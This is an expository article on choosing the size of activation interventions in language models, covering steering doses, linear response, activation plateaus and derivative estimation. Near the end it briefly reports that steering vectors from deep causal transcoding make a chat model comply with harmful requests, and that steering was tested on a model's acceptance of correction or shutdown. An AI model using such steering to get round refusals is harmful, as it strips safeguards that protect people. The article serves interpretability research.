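# How large should an intervention on a neural network's activations be? Locality, activation scale and the natural range of activations in steering and ablation

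## Changing a network's activations, and what the size of a change means

In an activation intervention, a researcher runs a neural network up to some layer, changes the numbers computed there (the activations), lets the network finish, and compares the output with what it would have been without the change. Some people do this with language models to find out what a part of the network contributes to an answer. Others do it to control a model's behaviour without retraining it, for instance to make it refuse more often or flatter less. Both groups have to decide how large the change should be, and the choice affects what they can conclude from the result.

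### The residual stream and its normalisation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector of $d$ numbers and pass these vectors through a stack of blocks. Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines most closely, has 28 blocks, $d = 2048$ and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Llama 2 7B Chat, which many steering experiments use, has 32 blocks and $d = 4096$.

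The vector that the network holds at one layer and one token position is the activation, $h$. A block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the activation. Each reads it, computes an update and adds the update on:

$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h_{\text{mid}})).$$

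(The attention part also reads the vectors at earlier positions, which the formula leaves out.) This running vector is called the residual stream, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole account of the transformer on it. The main consequence of this design, stated as a proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), is that the stream after any block is the initial vector plus every update so far, and that components can pass information along only through the stream. This is why most interventions happen there. After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p(w) = e^{z_w} / \sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}$.

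Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at block 10 is still part of the sum at the end, along with any changes it caused in the later blocks' outputs. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the final logits as a function of the original stream, the added vector, and a remainder that contains those changes.

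The "Norm" in the formulas matters for any discussion of size. The older version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

Here $g$ is a learned vector of gains, one per entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use this version, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Doubling $h$ doubles $\text{RMS}(h)$, so the block's input stays the same. A displacement of length 10 can therefore be drastic for a short activation but trivial for a long one. The normalisation applies only to the copy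 passed to the block, so the stream itself keeps its length, which differs a good deal between layers and between models.

There are two common ways to state the length of a vector, and confusing them is easy. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}$. The RMS activation is the size of a typical entry. Since $\sum_i h_i^2 = d \cdot \text{RMS}(h)^2$,

$$\|h\|_2 = \sqrt{d}\;\text{RMS}(h).$$

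The factor is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ for Llama 2 7B Chat and about 45 for Qwen3-1.7B. So "we scaled the vector to the size of the activation" can describe two interventions whose sizes differ by this factor, depending on which definition of size the writer used.

### Steering, patching and ablation

Every intervention replaces $h$ with $h + \delta$ for some displacement $\delta$. What differs is where $\delta$ comes from.

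In **steering**, the researcher picks a direction in advance and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The usual recipe for $v$ is a difference of means. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, goes through it with a dataset about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones. One question offers ten dollars now or a hundred after a week. Braun appends the impatient answer to one copy of the prompt and the patient answer to another, runs Llama 2 7B Chat on both, and records the activation at the answer letter in layer 13. Doing this for 250 questions gives 250 pairs, and the steering vector is the average difference:

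$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right) = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

The second equality shows that averaging the paired differences is the same as subtracting one group's mean from the other's. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore moves an activation by exactly the distance between the two group means. The length of $v$ comes from the data, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same for different behaviours or layers.

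Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a "feature", and researchers can often associate it with a concept by reading the text on which it is active.

**Patching** takes the new value from a different input:

$$h_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_{\text{source}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}.$$

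*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, with "The Colosseum" as the subject. The third run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with its stored clean value. If the third run produces "Paris" and the second did not, that component probably carries something the answer depends on. The two prompts determine the length of $\delta$, so the researcher does not set a strength.

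**Ablation** takes something away. To remove a single direction, given as a vector $u$ of length 1, the researcher subtracts the activation's projection onto it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

The displacement has length $|h \cdot u|$, which is large when the activation has a large component along that direction and zero when it has none. One can also ablate a whole part of the network, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs.

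### What "strength" refers to

Steering is the case where someone has to choose a number, and the literature uses the word "strength" for at least three different numbers.

One is the coefficient $\alpha$. Braun and Taimeskhanov and colleagues both call it the steering strength. By itself it fixes nothing, because the same $\alpha$ multiplies vectors of very different lengths. The length of the displacement, $\|\delta\|_2 = |\alpha|\,\|v\|_2$, does say how far the activation moved, but only in the units of that particular layer. The relative dose divides this by the typical length of activations at the layer:

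$$\eta = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\text{typical } \|h\|_2}.$$

Suppose $v$ has length 40, activations at the layer have a typical length of 300, and $d = 4096$. With $\alpha = 1$ throughout, four conventions that all appear reasonable on paper give these displacements:

| What $\alpha$ multiplies | Length of $\delta$ | Relative dose $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| the raw vector $v$ | 40 | 0.13 |
| $v$ rescaled to length 1 | 1 | 0.003 |
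| $v$ rescaled to length 1, times RMS activation | 4.7 | 0.016 |
| $v$ rescaled to length 1, times the L2 norm of the activation | 300 | 1 |

The numbers are made up, but the first and last rows are close to a real case. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that takes both images and text, reports mean activation lengths of about 244 to 391 at the three layers it considers, against 33 to 59 for the difference-of-means vectors. The study uses the vector's own length as the unit. Using the activation's length would have made each unit of $\alpha$ roughly seven times as large as the average contrast between fearful and neutral scenes in the data, and the researchers expected that to produce degenerate text. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also uses the letter $\alpha$, but measures it in units of the activation's length and sweeps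 it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 is therefore a change half as long as the activation in the second paper, but a much smaller change in the first.

Using the same steering coefficient on different models can produce a spurious trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models of several sizes towards concepts such as Paris and measured the effect on neutral prompts. With raw vectors and a fixed coefficient, the effect grew steadily from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 14-billion one, which looks like an ability that emerges with scale. But the raw vector's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times the activation's, with no clear relation to model size, so the relative size of the change differed between models. When they expressed strength as a fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength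 on held-out concepts, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer significant. I wouldn't attribute the original trend to the units alone, because it also disappeared when they changed only the outcome measure.

"Typical length" can also be measured in more than one way. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, averages $\|h\|_2$ over many unsteered activations at the layer, so the push is the same size for every token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* scales each push to the length of the activation it changes, which keeps the dose (the ratio of the two lengths) constant across tokens. Published doses vary widely. Raj uses $\eta = 0.20$ to compare steering at seven depths in four models. Kazei reports pushes of up to the activation's own length, a dose of 1, which turned most of Qwen3-1.7B's confident wrong answers into the opening words of a refusal.

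Even a well-defined dose doesn't specify the direction of a displacement, and two displacements with equal $\eta$ can have very different effects on the model. Raj took 109 steering settings and replaced each learned vector with random ones of the same length. On average, the learned vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124, while the random ones raised it by almost nothing.

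### Measuring the effect

The outcome measure also influences which changes look large. Four of them come up repeatedly.

The **logit difference**, $z_r - z_{r'}$, compares two candidate answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The softmax denominator cancels, so the difference equals $\log\big(p(r)/p(r')\big)$, the log of the odds between the two. In patching, Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 corresponds to the corrupted run and 1 to full recovery of the clean run's value. The measure is continuous and detects small shifts, but it leaves out every other token, so "Paris" can score far above "Rome" even when the model assigns nearly all its probability to a third token, such as a comma.

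**KL divergence** looks at the whole vocabulary. With $P$ the next-token distribution before the intervention and $Q$ the one after,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It measures how much the output changed but not whether the change was intended, so it is useful for detecting disturbance on unrelated prompts.

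**Cross-entropy** is the average of $-\log p(\text{actual next token})$ over a body of text, and it rises when the model gets worse at predicting that text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compute it on a million tokens of web text to see how much steering towards a concept reduces the model's general competence.

The last measure is the **share of sampled answers that a judge model marks as showing the target behaviour**. For each coefficient, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sample 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and ask another language model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept is present. This measure is closest to what a user would notice, but it is coarse, because the probability of the relevant words can rise a lot before any of them appears in a sample. Reading whole answers also exposes failures that comparing two tokens can't. In 12 of Raj's 288 sets of answers, each with one unsteered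 answer and one steered in either direction, at least one answer had not ended by the limit of 4,096 tokens.

A change to a network's activations can be too small to measure or too large to be informative. For someone who wants to control a model, Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that with too little steering the behaviour doesn't appear, and with too much the model's performance breaks down. For someone who wants to understand a model, a large change carries a further risk. It may produce a clear effect by putting the network in a state that no ordinary input would cause, and the effect may then reveal little about how the network normally works. A small change avoids that risk, and the model's response to it is roughly proportional to its size (the first-order response), but the response may be lost among the other things that move the output. There may be no range of sizes that avoids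 both problems, and if there is one, it may differ between layers of the same model as well as between models.

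## Local interventions: linear response and flat regions

A network's response to a small enough change in its activations is linear, so a single matrix describes it. Fix a prompt, a layer and a token position, and let $f$ be the function that the remaining layers compute from the activation there. Its output can be the logits or the activation at some later layer. Then

$$f(h+\delta) = f(h) + J\delta + r(\delta), \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

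The matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, holds the partial derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with entry $j$ of $h$. The product $J\delta$ is the first-order response, and the remainder $r(\delta)$ is whatever it misses. A displacement is local if the remainder is small beside the first-order response, for instance

$$\|r(\delta)\|_2 \le 0.1\,\|J\delta\|_2.$$

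The choice of 0.1 is arbitrary. The leading part of the remainder is quadratic in $\delta$, so making $\delta$ ten times longer multiplies the first-order response by ten and the remainder by about a hundred. The relative error therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of $\delta$. How fast it grows depends on the direction of $\delta$, the prompt, the layer and the choice of output.

The normalisation before each block gives a rough idea of how the error of a linear approximation grows with dose. If RMSNorm has no gains and the displacement $\delta$ is perpendicular to $h$, with length $\eta$ times that of $h$, the exact output is proportional to $(h+\delta)/\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, while the first-order prediction is proportional to $h+\delta$. The ratio of remainder to first-order response is $(\sqrt{1+\eta^2}-1)/\eta$, or about $\eta/2$ for small $\eta$. That is 10% at a dose of 0.2,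 which Raj used to compare depths, and 41% at a dose of 1, the top of Kazei's range. The network has many other non-linear steps, and later ones can add to this error or partly cancel it.

One can test for locality without computing $J$. If the response is linear, halving $\delta$ halves the effect and reversing $\delta$ reverses it. The reversal test misses cubic terms, which also change sign, so both tests are worth running.

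"Locality" also has two meanings unrelated to the size of an intervention. In model editing, where researchers change a network's weights to alter a stored fact, it usually means that answers to unrelated questions stay the same. It can also refer to localisation, which means finding where in the network a behaviour is computed. An intervention's size is separate from how much of the network it touches. Zeroing a single attention head may cause a very large displacement, and a tiny change can be applied at every layer. Success in one sense of locality also doesn't guarantee success in another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) cites earlier work in which the place where a model holds information was not always the best place to edit it.

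### Measuring size at the output

Euclidean length treats all $d$ directions alike, and the rest of the network does not. An alternative is to measure a displacement by how much it changes the next-token distribution. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the logits. The new probabilities are $q(w) \propto p(w)e^{\Delta z_w}$, and putting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\Delta z}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p[\Delta z] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_p(\Delta z),$$

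where $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\text{Var}_p$ are the mean and variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the original probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit gives zero variance, as it should, because softmax ignores such a shift. In matrix form the variance is $\Delta z^\top F\,\Delta z$ with $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, the Fisher information of the softmax. Substituting the first-order response $\Delta z \approx J\delta$, with $J$ now the Jacobian of the logits,

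$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top F J.$$

There is no first-order term, so doubling a small displacement quadruples the divergence.

The same change in the logits can have a large or very small effect, depending on the original probabilities. Suppose there are only two tokens and the intervention widens the gap between their logits by 1. The formula gives a divergence of 0.125 if each token had probability 0.5, but only 0.005 if one of them had probability 0.99.

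Shafran and Geva tested the approximation on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along 64 random directions, at 14 lengths from 0.3 to 128, and compared the predicted divergence with the observed one. The two agreed closely across this range of lengths at 60% of the models' depth.

The eigenvalues of $G$ describe how sensitivity is spread over directions. One way to count the sensitive directions is $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, which equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. The median count ranged from 23 in Qwen-2.5-7B to 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, about 1% of the dimensions available. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13. The sensitive directions also change with the context. Because so few directions are sensitive, most of a random displacement's length lies along directions that have little effect on the later layers. At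 equal length, difference-of-means directions had a median $\sqrt{v^\top G v}$ 90% higher than that of random directions, which corresponds very roughly to 3.6 times the divergence.

A large change in the output needn't be the intended change, though. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses some concept and a 0 elsewhere. To first order, the change in the concept's total probability is

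$$\sigma_p(J\delta)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r, J\delta).$$

The first factor is the output-based size again. The middle factor equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the probability the concept already has, so it is 0.5 when $P$ is 0.5 but only 0.01 when $P$ is 0.0001. The last factor, the correlation, measures whether the logit changes favour the concept's tokens over the others. When Shafran and Geva steered towards 50 concepts in 16,000 stretches of web text, a low first factor cut the effect by 84% and a low middle factor cut it by 95%. A low correlation could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed it.

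The middle factor also helps explain why moderate steering rarely introduces anything new. As long as the text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the added probability. Random directions gave the same pattern as learned ones, which suggests that this limit comes from the prompt rather than the choice of vector.

### Estimating patching effects from gradients

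Linear response has a practical use in patching. Testing components one at a time takes a separate run for each, and Llama 2 7B Chat has 1,024 attention heads before anyone starts distinguishing token positions. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. For a scalar outcome $M$, such as the logit difference,

$$M(h_{\text{source}}) - M(h_{\text{target}}) \approx \nabla M(h_{\text{target}})\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}).$$

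Attribution patching takes one run on each prompt to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradient for every component. The right-hand side is the effect of moving the activation a vanishingly small fraction of the way to its source value, scaled up to the whole distance. Attribution patching therefore uses an infinitesimal intervention to estimate the effect of a change whose size depends on how far apart the activations are on the two prompts.

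Gradient estimates of a patch's effect fail most clearly under saturation. Suppose an attention head is choosing between two earlier positions, and the first position's score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the gap is about 0.0003. If the patch moves the gap from 8 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.003. A component that decides the answer can therefore look irrelevant, because a small change in the gap barely affects the weight when the softmax is saturated.

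Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations repairs much of this, since

$$M(h+\delta) - M(h) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(h+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt$$

holds exactly for smooth $M$. Each extra point costs another forward and backward pass, and the points in between are blends that the model may never produce by itself.

Gradients can still rank candidate interventions well when they mispredict the size of the effects. In one experiment, Shafran and Geva steered only a quarter of the token positions, choosing at each step those with the highest predicted first-order effect. This beat choosing positions at random in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average, on a score that combines fluency with how clearly the concept appears. The interventions in such steering experiments are far from infinitesimal, so the gradient at zero evidently carries some information about the effects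 of larger interventions.

### Plateaus around natural activations

How informative the linear response is depends on the shape of the response between zero and the intervention size of interest. That shape is unusual in GPT-2, an older model. In *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) ran the smallest version (12 blocks, $d = 768$) on ten-token snippets of web text and perturbed the activation at the last position, just before the second block. As a control, they drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones and perturbed them in the same way.

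KL divergence rose immediately around the artificial points, but around real activations it barely changed until the researchers had rotated the activation by about 40°, keeping its length fixed. A 40° rotation displaces a vector by $2\sin 20° \approx 0.68$ times its length, so this flat region, which they call an activation plateau, extends to displacements that seem large.

Some of the flatness comes from measuring the effect with KL divergence, which is quadratic near zero and so starts flat for any smooth network. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got step-like KL curves even when they perturbed the activation right before the unembedding, with no blocks left to process it. The control in the original experiment partly addresses this concern, because the artificial points were evaluated with the same measure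 and showed no plateau. But a plateau in KL alone is little evidence about the computation between the perturbation and the output.

Giglemiani and colleagues therefore tracked the Euclidean distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations after the last block. With this measure the plateau is not flat. The distance grows linearly at first and then shoots up. They moved activations in 100 steps of length 0.5, against a typical activation length of about 56, and recorded where the slope first departed from its initial value by more than 10% and where it was steepest. Converted to lengths, with the relative dose in brackets, the averages over 1,000 perturbations of each type are:

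| Direction of the push | Slope departs by 10% | Slope is steepest |
|---|---|---|
| towards another real activation | 12.1 (0.22) | 20.6 (0.37) |
| towards a random point with natural mean and covariance | 14.9 (0.27) | 26.2 (0.47) |

This is close to a direct measurement of where locality ends, at least for one early layer of one small model. It slightly overestimates the local range, because the curve records only how far the late activation moved, so a response that changed direction while growing steadily would count as linear. The 10% point also varies widely, with a standard deviation of around 4.4 units of length for pushes towards real activations.

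The average distance to the target activations in this experiment was about 40, more than three times the distance at which the response stopped being linear. Patching a whole residual-stream activation from an unrelated prompt therefore moves the activation well outside the range where a gradient approximates the effect. Replacing one head's output, or patching between two prompts that differ in a single word, usually moves the activation much less, so the gradient is more likely to be accurate.

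These results are hard to reconcile with Shafran and Geva's, where a quadratic formula held for pushes of length up to 128. The choice of directions may explain the difference. Shafran and Geva used isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere, and Heimersheim and Mendel had found models much less sensitive to such directions than to ones with the natural covariance. Shafran and Geva's pushes may therefore not have reached an edge.

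### A flawed comparison, and its repair

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that a real activation leaves the plateau sooner when pushed towards another real activation than when pushed towards a random point. That would fit the idea that a network is most sensitive to changes along the directions it uses to represent concepts, since two real activations should differ in a limited number of concepts. In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the report expressing less confidence in this result.

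*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, a follow-up by Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim (2024), explains why. The direction from the original activation to a target is $x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{base}}$, so moving along it also removes some of the original activation. The earlier comparison therefore mixed the effect of adding the target with the effect of removing the original. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations unrelated to the original, either two real activations or two random points with the same covariance as real activations. They perturbed activations in the middle of GPT-2 on about two million tokens, with perturbation lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that point in the model are about 82 apart on average.

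When the direction did not include the original activation, the output changed less on average, and real differences had almost no advantage over random ones. The gap between the two kinds of target in Giglemiani and colleagues' results may have the same cause, since their directions also start from the original activation. This criticism does not undermine the evidence for the plateaus themselves. Isotropic directions still had clearly weaker effects than either kind of difference, so almost any learned direction will look special against a random baseline that ignores the natural covariance. Earlier work had found that sparse autoencoders' reconstruction errors disturb the model far more than isotropic noise of the same length. Compared with a baseline that accounts for the covariance, these errors no longer looked abnormal overall, though the comparison still varied between layers.

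### Stable regions in larger models

If each natural activation sits on a plateau, there must be edges between the plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for these edges by moving in a straight line between two prompts' activations, $A$ and $B$, taken after the first block. They ran the remaining blocks on $A + t(B-A)$ for 50 values of $t$ between 0 and 1 and measured how far the final activation moved from its value at $t = 0$.

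In one pair, "The house at the end of the street was" ended with either "very" or "in", which call for different continuations. The output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. When the prompts ended in near-equivalents, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at an almost constant rate. In the paper's interpretation, activations divide into stable regions, with dissimilar prompts in different regions and similar prompts in the same one.

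On 1,000 pairs of unrelated snippets from books, the jump was sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The untrained OLMo network gave nearly straight lines, and the jump sharpened over training. So models learn plateaus, and an account based on GPT-2 probably understates the effect in bigger models. Results were similar in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma. Patching after the seventh block of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump.

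A path like this usually crosses one such boundary, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the last feedforward layer switch sign along the way. The non-linearity that ends a plateau is therefore much coarser than the switching of single neurons.

The effect per unit of displacement is low on the plateau, high at the edge and low again beyond it. A measurement at a very small displacement estimates the plateau's slope, and extrapolating linearly from it can miss most of the effect of a moderate displacement that crosses an edge. The KL divergence on the plateau may also be so small that sampling noise hides it.

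### Do plateaus reflect error correction?

The usual theoretical explanation starts from superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The concepts' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active concept produces a faint false signal along many others. Such a network would need to suppress faint signals while still responding to real ones. A random push adds only a little along each of many concept directions, so the network would tend to suppress it like noise, whereas a push along a single concept's direction should affect the output at a smaller size.

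Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measure this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotate an early activation towards a chosen direction and record how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the lower of the two maximum responses. A single threshold for all directions had failed because sensitivities, measured by KL divergence, differed by a factor of up to about 70.

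The informative comparison is between pure directions and mixtures. When a push towards a mixture breaks the plateau, part of the displacement lies along each of the two directions. Let $x$ be the part along the first direction, as a fraction of what a push along that direction alone would need, and let $y$ be the same fraction for the second. They vary the proportions of the mixture and fit

$$x^p + y^p = 1.$$

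If $p = 2$, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse, and once each axis is rescaled, a mixture of directions leaves the plateau at the same displacement as a pure direction. If $p > 2$, the edge bulges outwards between the axes, so a mixture needs a larger displacement. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times the displacement that either direction needs alone.

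Across 318 pairs of difference-of-means directions in Gemma-2-9B, for concepts such as wealth, gender and particular languages, the mean exponent was 2.42 and the median 2.30. The most active directions from a sparse autoencoder averaged 2.28. Random directions, principal components and differences between randomly paired activations all came out between 2.03 and 2.05. The result for difference-of-means directions held in five more models and under changes of layer, threshold and outcome measure. (Plateaus did appear in Gemma this time.)

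The effect is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction. The researchers argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network where they knew the true directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell towards 2 as they rotated away from those directions.

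The output-based measure of size, $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, can only produce an exponent of $p = 2$, because its contours are ellipses, as are those of any increasing function of it. A quadratic form also has at most $d$ non-zero eigenvalues, which is too few to favour more than $d$ concepts. The Jacobian and Fisher information at the starting point therefore can't account for the shape of the plateau's edge. This is consistent with the formula for small displacements, because the threshold lies far outside the local range.

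It is less certain whether this is error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might reflect a more general robustness that training produces, or a mechanism that pulls activations back to the region they naturally occupy. In their preliminary attempts to find concepts by maximising $p$, they found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like concepts. The finding that the network responds differently to certain directions holds under any of these explanations.

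### Choosing a length when searching for directions

Some methods look for steering vectors by searching for displacements that have a large effect downstream, with no labelled examples of the behaviour. They can't avoid the question of size, because the best direction for a tiny push may not be the best one for a large push. Mack and Turner's MELBO (from "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors") fixes a length $R$ and optimises a direction $\theta$:

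$$\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\;\|\Delta(R\theta)\|_2,$$

where $\Delta(R\theta)$ is the change in activations at a later layer when the researcher adds $R\theta$ at an earlier one. As $R$ shrinks, $\Delta(R\theta)$ approaches $RJ\theta$, with $J$ the Jacobian between the two layers. The solution is then the top right singular vector of $J$, which is the input direction that $J$ stretches most.

Deep causal transcoding, a successor to MELBO, learns many directions at once by fitting a small network with one hidden layer to the function $\Delta(R\theta)$. Its loss compares the derivatives of the two functions at $\theta = 0$, and the $k$-th derivative of $\Delta(R\theta)$ carries a factor $R^k$. With a small $R$ the Jacobian dominates the fit, and it can identify the underlying directions only if they are exactly perpendicular, which superposition rules out. With a large $R$ the fit depends on high-order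 derivatives, which are likely to be noisy. The calibration rule looks for a value in between:

1. Draw a number of random unit directions $v_\ell$.
2. Compute the first-order response $Jv_\ell$ for each.
3. Find the $R$ at which the total squared remainder reaches a preset level $\lambda$:

$$\sum_\ell \left\|\Delta(Rv_\ell) - R\,Jv_\ell\right\|_2^2 = \lambda.$$

The quantity inside the sum is the remainder $r(\delta)$ from the definition of locality, so the rule sets $R$ beyond the local range by a controlled amount. The reasoning is that a network's meaningful computation happens where it is non-linear, for instance where it filters out interference between concepts. With ten blocks between the two layers, $\lambda = 0.5$ worked across a variety of models with around 7 billion parameters. The rule doesn't divide the remainder by the first-order response, so $\lambda$ depends on the units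 of the later layer and on the number of directions drawn. A ratio would be easier to carry over to a new model. The calibration also uses random directions, so if concept directions leave the plateau sooner, the chosen $R$ will take them further past its edge than it takes random directions on average.

Power Steering instead uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian themselves. It finds them by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by $J^\top J$ and rescales it, without needing the full matrix. This takes about 15 passes through the model for one pair of layers, so it is feasible to map every pair. But a linear approximation determines neither the vector's length nor its sign, so the user has to choose both afterwards.

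The vectors first had a fixed length of 10 at every layer of Qwen3-8B, where feedforward outputs have lengths of about 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. Early-layer vectors produced incoherent text, and late-layer vectors looked artificially weak. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream fixed both problems. That ratio is beyond the point where the response in GPT-2 stopped being linear, and close to the dose at which the response rose most steeply towards another real activation.

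So the method takes its directions from the slope at zero but applies them at a size where the slope no longer predicts the response. They still work better than one might expect. On questions about whether Qwen3-14B would accept correction or shutdown, Jacobian vectors steered about as well as MELBO vectors. In a small base model, one Jacobian vector raised accuracy on a simple arithmetic format from 6% to 90% by making the model write out its steps. For getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests, however, deep causal transcoding with a calibrated $R$ found vectors that generalised better than the Jacobian vectors.

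## Why the effects of small interventions are hard to measure

Backpropagation gives the exact slope of a logit at an intervention size of zero, but many outcomes people care about aren't logits. For example, whether a whole answer counts as a refusal depends on many randomly sampled tokens. The obvious way to estimate the slope of such an outcome is to steer slightly in each direction, sample answers and compare them. Simulation researchers call this a finite-difference estimate. *Estimating Sensitivities* (Glasserman, 2004) covers the same problem in finance, where traders can often observe a price but not its sensitivity to its inputs.

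### The best step for a noisy measurement

Let $f(s)$ be the probability that an answer shows some behaviour when a researcher adds a displacement of length $s$ along a fixed direction, with negative $s$ meaning the opposite direction. The researcher samples $n$ answers at $+s$ and another $n$ at $-s$, all independent, and computes

$$\hat D = \frac{\bar Y(s) - \bar Y(-s)}{2s},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. In a Taylor expansion of $f$ around zero, the constant and quadratic terms are the same on both sides and cancel. The cubic term survives, so

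$$\mathbb{E}[\hat D] \approx f'(0) + B s^2, \qquad B = \frac{f'''(0)}{6}.$$

If a single answer has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two means has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, and dividing the difference by $2s$ divides its variance by $4s^2$. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$\text{MSE} \approx B^2 s^4 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2ns^2}.$$

It is smallest at

$$s^* = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{4B^2 n}\right)^{1/6}.$$

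The best step therefore shrinks only as $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. The mean squared error at the best step falls as $n^{-2/3}$. Comparing steered answers with unsteered ones is less accurate, because the quadratic term no longer cancels and the bias grows in proportion to $s$. The best step then shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, and the mean squared error falls only as $n^{-1/2}$.

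Duplay, Lam and Zhang (2018), in *Achieving Optimal Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Online Derivative Estimation*, checked these rates by estimating the slope of $\sin x$ at $x = 1$ from observations with a noise variance of 1. The fitted exponents were −0.66 for the two-sided method and −0.54 for the one-sided method, close to the predicted −2/3 and −1/2. With 10,000 pairs of observations, the two-sided method had a mean squared error 20 times smaller. They also varied the two-sided step with 50,000 pairs and found that too small a step can increase the error as much as too large a step. Compared with a step of about 0.17, a step of 0.027 made the error about 40 times larger, and a step of 0.95 made it about 17 times larger.

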